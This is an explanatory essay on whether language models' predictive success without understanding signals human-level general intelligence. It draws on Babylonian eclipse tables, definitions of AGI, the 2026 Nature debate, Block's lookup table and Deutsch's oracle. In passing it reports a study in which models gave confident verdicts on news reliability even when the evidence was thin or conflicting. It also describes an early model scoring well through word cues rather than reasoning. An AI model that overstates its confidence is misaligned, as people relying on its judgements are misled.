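# Does predictive power without understanding show that AI is approaching human-level general intelligence?

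## What is being claimed, and what "without understanding" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly the breadth and depth of cognitive ability that people have. Most earlier AI systems fell far short on breadth. A chess program, for example, can only play chess. Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have a much wider range. One model can translate, write programs, discuss a contract and work through a proof. Companies achieved this range mainly by training ever larger networks to predict text, and nobody can yet explain in detail how they do these tasks.

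Some people close to the work think AGI is already here. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). This was his personal view, and OpenAI does not officially call Astra AGI, according to Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus (2026), in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argue that people who make such claims mistake ever better statistical approximation for intelligence. The two camps often use "understanding" and "AGI" in different senses, so some, but not all, of the disagreement is about words.

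### How the models learn

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In next-token prediction, the model receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that might follow. Suppose the training data contain the sentence "Ana dropped the ice cube into hot tea, and five minutes later the cube was gone." Given everything up to "was", the model might assign a probability of 0.7 to "gone", 0.1 to "tiny" and almost nothing to "purple". The training program then computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.7 for "gone" gives an error of about 0.36, while a probability of 0.01 would give about 4.6. The program adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to make "gone" slightly more probable after that text, then moves on to the next token.

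Repeating this procedure over a large share of the written web produces a network with billions or trillions of tuned parameters. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct answers. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the complexity researcher David Krakauer describe the result as a complex statistical model of how words and phrases correlate (*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, 2022). Researchers dispute whether it is also something more, and the ice cube example shows why. The training error is the same whether a model gives "gone" a high probability because its parameters encode something about heat and ice or because "ice", "hot" and "gone" tend to appear near each other.

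Models are first trained to predict text. Companies then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests, and training raises the probability of outputs that earned a reward. No person needs to have written the successful answer beforehand. The model still produces one token at a time, each with a probability, but the probabilities now reflect what earned reward instead of estimating what some author would have written next.

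Companies also run the models as agents. The model's output triggers an action, such as a search or a mouse click, the result comes back as new input, and this repeats until the task is finished. Fried reports that in OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also booking a tennis court. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, concludes that evaluators should now test the whole system, including its tools, partly because outsiders often cannot separate the model from the rest. The paper concedes that the intelligence attributed to a model then depends on its tools, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

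"Just a text predictor" is therefore a fair description of the first stage of training and of the output format, but it leaves out the rewards and the tools. Their presence alone doesn't show that the later stages add understanding, since a system can also learn to earn rewards by following rules of thumb.

### Two meanings of "without understanding"

"Without understanding" can mean that the model gets the right answers without grasping what causes the things it predicts, or that the people who build it can construct and improve a network without being able to say how it reaches its results internally. The debate is about the model, and there is little dispute that the builders lack this understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer call the inner workings of these networks largely opaque, and add that even the researchers building them have limited intuitions about systems of such scale.

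Neither kind of ignorance implies the other. A ten-year-old can understand why ice melts, and a teacher can confirm this with a few questions, although no neuroscientist could trace the steps through the child's brain. So a network's opacity is not evidence that it lacks understanding, though it does remove one way of checking. The eclipse tables of ancient Babylon come close to the reverse case, a predictor whose every step is visible but which involves no grasp of causes.

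Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses return after 223 lunar months, about 18 years and 11 days, a period now called the Saros. A very similar eclipse follows after one Saros because three cycles of the Moon nearly realign. An eclipse requires a new or full Moon close to a node, one of the two points where the Moon's path crosses the Sun's, and how the eclipse looks depends on the Moon's distance from Earth. According to Espenak's *Eclipses and the Saros*, 223 intervals from new Moon to new Moon take 6,585.32 days, 242 returns to the same node take 6,585.36 days, and 239 returns to the Moon's closest point to Earth take 6,585.54 days.

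The Babylonians could predict eclipses without any of this geometry, using a long record and some counting. *Eclipse Prediction and the Length of the Saros in Babylonian Astronomy* (Brack-Bernsen and Steele, 2005) reconstructs their method. Eclipse possibilities usually come six months apart, and occasionally five. Filling the 223 months of a Saros with as many six-month gaps as will fit gives 33 gaps of six months and 5 gaps of five (33 × 6 + 5 × 5 = 223), or 38 eclipse possibilities. Once the short gaps are spread evenly and the table is anchored to an observed eclipse, it gives the month of every later possibility. Astronomers were using the scheme by about 575 BC at the latest. They almost certainly developed it for eclipses of the Moon, then applied it to the Sun by analogy.

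Its record was good. *Babylonian Predictions of Lunar and Solar Eclipse Times* (1996) compares 61 surviving predictions of solar eclipses with modern computation. All 61 correspond to eclipses that were visible somewhere on Earth, and the typical timing error was just under two hours. But the eclipses were often visible only in places far from Babylon. The Saros exceeds a whole number of days by about eight hours, in which the Earth turns a further 120 degrees, so each solar eclipse in a series falls about a third of the way round the globe from the one before. As the historian Daryn Lehoux puts it in *Eclipses were once associated with the deaths of kings* (2024), the Babylonians could tell when someone would see a solar eclipse, but not who or where.

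Counting months also does not explain why eclipses recur, or why a given series ends after some 1,200 to 1,550 years. (It ends because the three rhythms do not match exactly and the mismatch builds up.) The astronomers did refine their arithmetic. According to Brack-Bernsen and Steele, by the middle of the sixth century BC they probably had numerical functions that tracked the varying length of the Saros very well. Even so, the 1996 comparison found no sign that predicted times improved over the last seven centuries BC.

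No one correctly predicted both the time and the place of a total solar eclipse until 1715. Edmond Halley, using Newton's theory of gravity, was right to within four minutes and 20 miles, according to Ancient Pages' *Humans Have Been Predicting Eclipses For Thousands Of Years*.

For AI, the Babylonian example shows only that a system can make correct predictions for a long time without an account of causes, and that this lack may become apparent only when someone asks a new kind of question. Large networks are less transparent than the Babylonian scheme, which anyone who can add can follow from start to finish, while the builders of large networks can't follow them in that way.

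### Signs of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer admit that "humanlike understanding" has no rigorous definition. They connect it with concepts, meaning internal models of things and situations that include knowledge of causes. Such models let people generalise, draw analogies, reason about what would have happened otherwise, test ideas by intervening in the world, and explain themselves to others. That list suggests several working signs of understanding, all of which the ice cube example can illustrate.

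Transfer is success on tasks that differ in kind from those in training. A system that understands melting should be able to predict what happens when someone stirs hot tea with a spoon made of gallium, a metal that melts at about 30 °C. A counterfactual question changes one condition and asks what would follow, such as what would have happened if Ana had left the cup outdoors at −20 °C for a day beforehand. Consistency means that the answer stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning, and changes when a small edit alters the meaning, as when "a freezer" replaces "hot tea". The last sign is an explanation that somebody else could apply to a new case. Fluency alone is weak evidence, because the training text is full of explanations of melting.

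A case in Mitchell and Krakauer's survey shows why these checks matter. BERT, an early language model from Google, reached near-human scores on a test of reasoning about arguments. Each item gave a short argument and two statements, and the task was to pick the statement consistent with the argument. In one item, the argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The two statements were that grand theft auto is a felony and that it is not. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, including "not", helped predict the right choice regardless of the argument. When they altered the test so that these cues no longer worked, BERT's scores fell to about the level of random guessing. Relying on such cues is called shortcut learning. The case also bears on the two meanings above, because people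 understood what the model was relying on, and this gave them a reason to deny that it understood the arguments.

BERT is a small, old model, so its failure isn't evidence about current ones. Mitchell and Krakauer draw the broader conclusion that any test might contain a pattern that permits near-perfect scores without humanlike understanding, because models with hundreds of billions of parameters can encode correlations far too subtle for people to notice. This is a reasonable warning about any single test, but it is harder to defend as a general position, because a critic could use it to dismiss every possible result. If a system used such correlations to succeed on new tasks, counterfactuals and rewordings, it would be unclear what "shortcut" still meant. Mitchell and Krakauer raise this problem themselves, and ask whether such a system would have a new, nonhuman form of understanding.

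In 2022 they judged that AI systems lacked these abilities apart from "limited sparks", but they were judging models such as GPT-3, which are now several generations old. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports Mitchell's view that adequate methods for measuring machine cognition still do not exist. She proposes adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals, whose abilities also cannot be established by asking them.

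### Rival definitions of AGI

According to Burnell and colleagues, the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, didn't know of Gubrud's paper when he coined the term again in 2001 as a title for a book Ben Goertzel was preparing. Unlike Gubrud's definition, the book's included a form of understanding. It required "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was created.

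Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter later tried to define intelligence itself, for any kind of machine. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that did not depend on particular senses, goals or hardware, and they had a good reason for going so far back to basics. Feats of memory and arithmetic once counted as hallmarks of human intelligence and turned out to be trivial for machines, and even chess gave way largely to brute-force search. The short form of their definition, from the earlier paper *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version is a weighted sum:

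Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward stays within a fixed bound. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple environments count most, but no finite set of tricks covers every environment in the sum.

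K cannot be computed in general, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) states that the measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure also doesn't specify a score for human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter among the original standards that current systems fail to meet, but anyone using the formula to judge whether a system meets the standard has to add a threshold.

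A second family of definitions sets separate thresholds for depth and breadth. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, illustrates the difference with a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI (2023) grades both. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "Emerging" general system is about equal to an unskilled human, a "Competent" one performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, and the highest level is "Superhuman". The scheme grades autonomy separately. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the scheme for being explicit, but says the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification.

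Burnell and colleagues have since proposed a way to fill in the details. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including perception, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system on each with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. A system that scored below the sample's median on even one faculty would count as having a significant weakness. Their framework deliberately covers only what a system accomplishes, not how. Under such a definition, a machine could be AGI even if its builders understood nothing about how it worked. The model's own understanding would matter only insofar as it affected performance, though some of it ought to show up in tests of learning and reasoning on unseen tasks.

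Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is closer to what governments and investors care about than the cognitive definitions are. It is stricter than those definitions in that a system must do better than people, not just match them. It is looser in that a system could take over most paid work and still be poor at something few employers pay for. The wording also leaves open whether manual work counts, which makes a large difference to when AGI would arrive. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a different phrase, "generally smarter than humans", and a system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

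These differences change the answer for the same system. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig of Stanford University declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Musser quotes Agüera y Arcas as dating its arrival to the point "when we started to have language". On DeepMind's levels, the models of 2023 were only "Emerging", and they were far from meeting the definition in OpenAI's Charter.

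### Arrival, progress and method

Three claims get mixed together in this debate. The first is that current systems already have human-level general intelligence. The second is that current gains bring AI measurably closer to it. The third is that scaling present methods, with larger networks, more data and more computing power, will be enough to get there. Mitchell and Krakauer quote the slogan "Scale is all you need" for this third claim.

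There can be strong evidence that AI is approaching human-level general intelligence without evidence that it has reached it. *A Definition of AGI* scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% of the level of a well-educated adult on a test of cognitive abilities, and its successor GPT-5 at 57%. If the test is sound, GPT-5 is a large advance but remains well short of that level. Chen and colleagues argued in a Comment in *Nature* that AI has already reached human-level general intelligence. In a reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe limits to current AI but write that these do not diminish recent progress.

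A system can improve greatly at one task without getting closer to general intelligence. Calculators became much faster during the twentieth century, and chess programs went from weak to unbeatable, but neither came any closer to it. A rising score supports the claim of progress when the gains are spread over many kinds of task, or when there is an independent reason to think that the one task draws on general ability. There was no such reason for chess, but Agüera y Arcas thinks there is one for predicting language, since it requires a good deal of knowledge about the world.

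The claim about method needs yet another kind of evidence, because we have to know what caused the gains. For example, according to Fried, OpenAI said that Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and that it was the company's first model for which other models played a significant part in supervising the training. If Astra outperforms its predecessors, that is progress whatever the reason, but we cannot tell from the comparison alone how much of it came from scale. The phrase "present methods" is also somewhat vague. If every new ingredient counts as a present method once it has worked, the claim can never turn out false.

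A claim about when AGI will arrive can be true while a claim about how it will be built is false, and vice versa. Scaling might be sufficient but require computers that nobody will build for ten years, in which case the slogan would be right and Brockman would be wrong. Or a laboratory might reach human breadth and depth next year by combining a language model with a newly invented kind of memory. AGI would then have arrived, but not by scaling the older methods.

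Not knowing how the models work matters most for the claim about method. We can check whether a system has reached human-level general intelligence by testing it thoroughly, much as the teacher tests the child. But the forecast that further scaling will close the remaining gap is an extrapolation from past gains, and it is hard to say how far those gains will continue without knowing why scale produced them. The Babylonians were in a similar position with any one series of eclipses. It had recurred on schedule for centuries, but they could not tell from the count of months when it would stop.

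## Arguments from behaviour and arguments from mechanism

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make the best-known recent argument that AGI has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, they argue that what current language models do is enough to credit them with general intelligence. Their argument does not rely on how the models work. Most of the published replies argue that how a system arrives at its answers also matters.

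### The case from behaviour

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Individual people have general intelligence, even though nobody is free of error or good at everything.
2. We credit people with it because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads.
3. Machines should face the same standard.
4. Current models do as much as we require of people, and in some respects more.
5. General intelligence is the best explanation of what they do.

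Chen and colleagues use "general intelligence" to mean ability across many domains, such as language, mathematics and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They set no exact threshold and treat people as the clear example.

Their evidence about the models comes in three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in a University of California article about the Comment. The Turing-test level consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a Turing test, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In one reported in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual people. The expert level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level means revolutionary scientific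 breakthroughs. According to the Comment, the best models had reached the Turing-test and expert levels by February 2026. It does not require superhuman achievements, since hardly any person would qualify.

More evidence came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the community around the proof-checking language Lean verified the proof.

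The last step of the argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. If a pupil gets thirty new long-division sums right, she may have guessed or copied from a neighbour, but the most likely explanation is that she can divide. Further evidence, such as a calculator in her lap, could overturn that inference. Chen and colleagues think the rival explanations of the models' success have become strained. They complain that each time a model succeeds, sceptics move their prediction of failure to the next harder task.

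### Parrots, world models, words and bodies

"Stochastic parrot" is a label from 2021 for a system that recombines patterns from its training text without understanding them. If that is all a model does, it should fail on truly new problems. Chen and colleagues reply that models now solve new mathematical problems and apply skills from one field to a distant one. This is a good reply to anyone who predicts such failure, as some people did. In Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion among philosophers and other readers, one commenter wrote that models can interpolate between examples but not extrapolate beyond them, so there was no reason to expect them to produce original proofs. The Riemann proof is strong evidence against this claim, even though Alpöge guided the model. Aaronson (2026) used the label as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have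 apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

A milder version of the objection is that models only interpolate, but so do people most of the time. This is hard to test because, as another commenter at Leiter Reports pointed out, a network's inputs vary along so many dimensions that almost every new one counts as extrapolation.

Other critics say that models lack a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change. The Comment answers that having one "requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed". On this definition, a model that correctly says what would have happened to Ana's ice cube at −20 °C has at least a partial world model of melting. Anyone who thinks a world model has to be something inside the system will feel that this settles the question by definition.

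One reply to the complaint that models know only words is that language is an extremely powerful way of compressing knowledge about reality. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gives an example where this compression loses something important. Judges' written opinions cite statutes and precedents but leave out some of the real reasons for a decision, such as a view about economic policy. As a result, he says, models decide cases more like law students than like judges. This does seem to limit what anyone could learn from the opinions alone. But a person who had read nothing else would have the same gap, and we would attribute it to ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence.

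Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence doesn't require a normally functioning body. They point out that people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. Two replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a Daily Nous discussion among philosophers, criticise this argument. Daniel Story notes that the Comment starts from the idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and some of those involve controlling a body. The alien might be intelligent and still not meet that description. Will Conner says the objection is that general intelligence requires receiving feedback from an environment and adapting to it, not that it requires limbs. Hawking had a body and a lifetime of such feedback, so he is a poor counterexample to Conner's version.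 A better answer would be to cite what models have learned without a body, and other kinds of feedback, such as a program failing its tests.

### Like outputs from unlike processes

In the long version of their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues object to inferring intelligence from behaviour. They write that psychologists have known for decades that very different processes can produce similar behaviour. They cite a 1964 experiment in which Herrnstein and Loveland trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people in them from photographs without. The pigeons could then sort photographs they had never seen, but this doesn't imply that they could reason flexibly about anything beyond the task.

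The pigeon example shows that success with new items of one kind is not enough. It is less effective against the Comment, which relies on the breadth of what models can do, because sorting photographs is only one task. Success that extended to writing working programs and discussing a contract would be much harder to dismiss.

Their other example is a 2025 study by Loru and colleagues, in which language models and people judged the reliability of news sources under identical conditions. The models and people often chose the same classifications. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people often lowered their confidence or withheld a firm judgement, while the models tended to give confident verdicts even if the input mentioned the uncertainty. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that people and models reached their judgements differently even when their outputs agreed.

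The overconfidence is a real fault, but the study supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw. The researchers found the difference by examining more behaviour than the final classification, including confidence and criteria. That is a good reason to distrust narrow tests, but it does not show that two systems could match in everything they do and still differ in intelligence. The other shortcomings listed in the reply, such as sensitivity to how a prompt is framed and dependence on people to set up and correct the work, can also be observed in behaviour.

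### What the origin of a system tells us

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) rejects holding people and machines to the same standard. Nobody fully understands how human thought arises, he says, and we have no explanation for it other than intelligence. But we built the models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He argues that this principle already explains their behaviour, so we don't need to attribute understanding to them as well. In his view, establishing AGI would require showing that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

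Companies train the network to predict tokens, but many different internal procedures could perform that task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes the task a model solves from the algorithm it uses. Similarly, knowing that natural selection produced brains by favouring whatever reproduced doesn't explain how a brain does long division. In Johnson's article, Bergen, one of the Comment's authors, admits that the systems work very well but "we do not understand why we were successful".

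Vannacci's demand also looks impossible to meet. A computer's hardware and program account for everything it does, whether or not it is intelligent. In a longer essay, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, Vannacci says we are justified in attributing intelligence to people because we lack an adequate alternative explanation. A complete neuroscience would remove that justification, but it would be strange if explaining how people think made them unintelligent or meant we had to stop calling them intelligent.

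The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better case for treating people and machines differently. He argues at Daily Nous that an inference to the best explanation has to use all the available evidence, including evidence about how a thing came about. Shoppers can tell at a glance that the fruit in a grocery grew on a plant, but a glance would no longer be enough if they learned that many people had been making imitation fruit. Similarly, a person's good answers are stronger evidence of knowledge if we know that the person has no phone.

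Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, applies this kind of suspicion to language models. Engineers optimise them to produce text that resembles a thinking person's work, so he considers it circular to treat the resemblance as proof of thought. How much this matters depends on the task. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a mindless imitator would pass a short conversation test 80% of the time and an intelligent system 90%. A pass then favours intelligence by a factor of only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the task is instead an unpublished problem with a checkable answer, which the imitator would solve 1% of the time and the intelligent system 30%, success favours intelligence by a factor of 30. The suspicion therefore undermines most of the evidence at the Turing-test level but much less of the evidence at the expert level. Salvaggio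 himself says that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that codes. A specialised problem-solver might also do well on the unpublished problem, so the Comment's argument still requires evidence from many different fields.

Edward Feser, in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, denies that this is a matter of weighing evidence. He argues that we know the magicians Penn and Teller only simulate magic from the kind of methods they use, and that no amount of skill would turn sleight of hand into real magic. Computers likewise can only simulate intelligence, he says, because they respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning. But a magician doesn't really saw a woman in half, whereas a machine can produce a real proof that other people can check. Feser would answer that the essence of intelligence is forming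 concepts and reasoning with them, and that proofs merely follow from it. He then has to explain why brains can do this and computers cannot, given that neurons also respond to voltages and chemicals rather than to meanings.

### The lookup table

Maudlin's deeper objection comes from a thought experiment in the philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which at least one party's contributions are all sensible. A very simple machine stores the list. When a judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. The machine could keep up its side of any one-hour conversation,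 but Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence is the programmers'.

Block concludes that no behaviour, actual or potential, is logically sufficient for intelligence, and that the processing inside matters too. *Behaviorism and psychologism* disputes this, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour itself shows that it lacks intelligence. Block accepts that an intelligent system can work differently from us. If Martians traded with us, wrote for our journals and turned out to think by very different means, he would call it chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. His argument requires only one kind of process that does not count as intelligent, and looking up a reply that somebody else thought of seems a good candidate.

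One objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it. Block considers an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation of 100 such sentences gives (10^15)^100, or 10^1500, possible strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, which is correct if the target is a definition of intelligence. The reply fails if the target is an inference to the best explanation, because a table of strings too large to fit in the universe is not a serious rival explanation.

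*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes the same contrast with a measure called intelligence density. For a table, this is the logarithm of the number of entries, divided by the storage they take up. A table of all 100-word conversations from a vocabulary of 10,000 words needs 10^400 entries, so its density is about 10^−400. A network with a trillion parameters holds very roughly 10^13 bits, so it can't be storing its conversations one by one. Maudlin answers at Daily Nous that language models are proof that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be far smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

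A table also contains no answers to problems its programmers never solved. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so cannot supply 13 × 12. Block's team would have had to find the Riemann proof themselves before they could store it. Block accepts the general point, writing that if people equip a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems, "the intelligence it exhibits is its own".

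Later in the paper, Block describes a machine that would solve new problems. It computes the path of every particle in your body and so makes a robot behave exactly as you would in any situation. Block thinks this machine is not intelligent either, because it computes trajectories in order to mimic your thinking. He offers this as an opinion that needs some discussion. It is much less compelling than his verdict on the table, because if the simulation produces a new proof, no programmer can take credit for having thought of it beforehand.

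So the lookup table doesn't count against systems that solve unseen problems, but it does weaken two of the Comment's replies. If a world model requires only correct answers to counterfactual questions, a table with enough of those answers has one. Chen and colleagues also say that people would regard an entity that answers any question accurately as profoundly intelligent. A large enough table would fit that description, at least for questions of limited length.

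Block briefly suggests a more practical design, a smaller table combined with a bag of tricks like those in Joseph Weizenbaum's early program, which imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to words such as "father". BERT's reliance on the word "not" was a similar trick. A large network might in principle be an enormous collection of such tricks, which is a much more realistic worry than the table. Researchers can investigate this from the outside by setting problems for which training is unlikely to have supplied a trick.

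### Two oracles

Chen and colleagues concede that models typically act only when a user gives them a task. They compare this with the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked, and conclude that intelligence does not require goals of one's own. The physicist David Deutsch had already used an oracle to show how little can follow from perfect predictions. In "The Theory of Everything", the opening chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, he imagines that an extraterrestrial gives us a device that predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing.

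If we described a spaceship and a planned test flight to this oracle, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off. It could not design the ship or tell us how to prevent the explosion. To work that out, we would have to understand how the ship was meant to function. The oracle would replace laboratories but would not supply new theories, and scientists would still have to decide which experiments to ask about. Deutsch adds that scientists reject most theories without testing them, because the explanations are bad. For example, we can dismiss the idea that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold without running a trial.

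The two oracles seem to lead to opposite conclusions about prediction and intelligence because they answer different questions. Deutsch's takes a description of an experiment and returns the result, while the one in the Comment answers any question, including why the ship exploded and what to change. Language models resemble Deutsch's oracle in that they learn by predicting, but the text they predict includes designs, diagnoses and theories. A model that could predict the next page of an expert accident report would have to produce the diagnosis. Even Deutsch's oracle might be more helpful than he allows. If we could describe the experiment precisely enough, we could ask the oracle to predict what a hundred engineers would write after studying the design for ten years to find out what is wrong with it.

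Deutsch's argument is therefore strong against systems that output only measurements or forecasts, but it does not directly apply to a system that outputs explanations. The remaining questions are whether that system's explanations are good and whether it can find new ones. People may also fail to understand a correct result. According to Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, the explanation of the Riemann proof is more than 250,000 pages long. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such proofs give people no insight. Both points concern people's understanding of the mathematics and leave open what the model understood.

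The comparison with Delphi has also drawn criticism. One commenter at Leiter Reports argues that in a truly new situation nobody has specified the task, so a generally intelligent system has to work out for itself what is worth doing. If the user has to decide that, the commenter argues, the generality belongs to the user. Another replies that models already set themselves subgoals while they work, and that companies have safety reasons for not letting them develop larger goals. The critic has a point about vague situations, since recognising the important problem is a large part of many jobs. We could test this skill by giving a system an unclear brief. Whether a system must also have desires of its own is a different question, and it is hard to see why a brilliant assistant with no ambitions would not be intelligent.

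### When mechanism matters to someone who sees only behaviour

Even someone who cares only about what a system does should care how it works, because she will rely on it in situations nobody has tested. Deutsch gives an example from weather forecasting. Tomorrow's wind may come from a nearby area of high pressure or a more distant hurricane. The forecast is the same in both cases, but people who know there is a hurricane will take more precautions.

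We already have much of this knowledge about other people. If someone explains a contract well, we can expect her to follow a simple story and to notice when two clauses contradict each other, because we know from long experience which human abilities go together. Melanie Mitchell argues in *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, that this does not carry over to AI, where skill at one task is a poor guide to skill at similar ones. This weakens the Comment's claim that we already have more evidence from models than we demand from people. We demand little evidence from a person because we know so much about people in general. The difference in standards comes from that knowledge, not from chauvinism, and it would apply to the first Martian as well.

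The same unevenness also limits what a sceptic can infer from failures, since failure on one task is no better a guide to performance on the next than success is. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) criticises researchers who conclude that models do not think because they fail scaled-up logic puzzles, or that models have no grasp of other people's minds because they fail altered tests.

Someone who cannot see inside a system can compensate by running more tests, especially of abilities she would take for granted in a person. Each new area of success leaves her less to infer, but she can never test everything, and several accounts of the system may fit all the results so far. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) similarly argues that a model's success in predicting human choices can be weak evidence for a theory when many theories fit the same observations.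 Tests of new cases can distinguish between some accounts of the system, and direct evidence about its mechanism can distinguish between others. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), interpretability techniques now let researchers add such evidence to behavioural test results.

### Results that would change a sceptic's mind

The charge that sceptics retreat after each success is fair against anyone who predicts a failure, sees the success and does not revise their view. It does not apply to Maudlin, because he has never said that models must fail at some task. When another commenter asked whether any performance could persuade him on the basis of output alone, he answered "No, of course not." However, we cannot use his position to predict what models will be able to do next year, and he still needs to explain which processes would count.

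SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a conversation on 24 September 2025 between Deutsch and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman asked what Deutsch would think if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI helped to produce a candidate framework for quantising gravity in November 2026. A candidate framework is not yet a solution, and Deutsch's test also requires the system to have chosen the problem for its own reasons,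 but a system could pass that test.

Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the *Nature* reply, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms. If AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. Marcus doesn't need to be confident to accept these odds, because the bet favours him on average as long as the chance that AI falls short is above 2,000/22,000, or about 9%. One reader also objected that the tasks include Pulitzer- and Oscar-calibre writing and Nobel-calibre discoveries, which would show more than AGI. AI could therefore do fewer than eight of the tasks and still meet the Comment's standard, which requires no more of a machine than of an individual person.

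Marcus's response to this year's mathematics is a harder case. In the reply to the Comment, Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted AI solutions to open problems partly because some of those problems were obscure. That objection doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but says that it isn't AGI, because the model needed extensive guidance from a brilliant mathematician. The earlier reply had already listed dependence on human help among the models' limits, so he didn't invent this reason after the proof. Still, he has lost one of his grounds for doubt, so the charge of retreating is partly justified. A fair next test would be a result of similar difficulty produced without expert guidance.

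In October, OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system that produced them might be a real step toward AGI, or might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. He reasonably complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the procedure, which would be evidence about mechanism, nor the failure rate, which would be evidence about behaviour.

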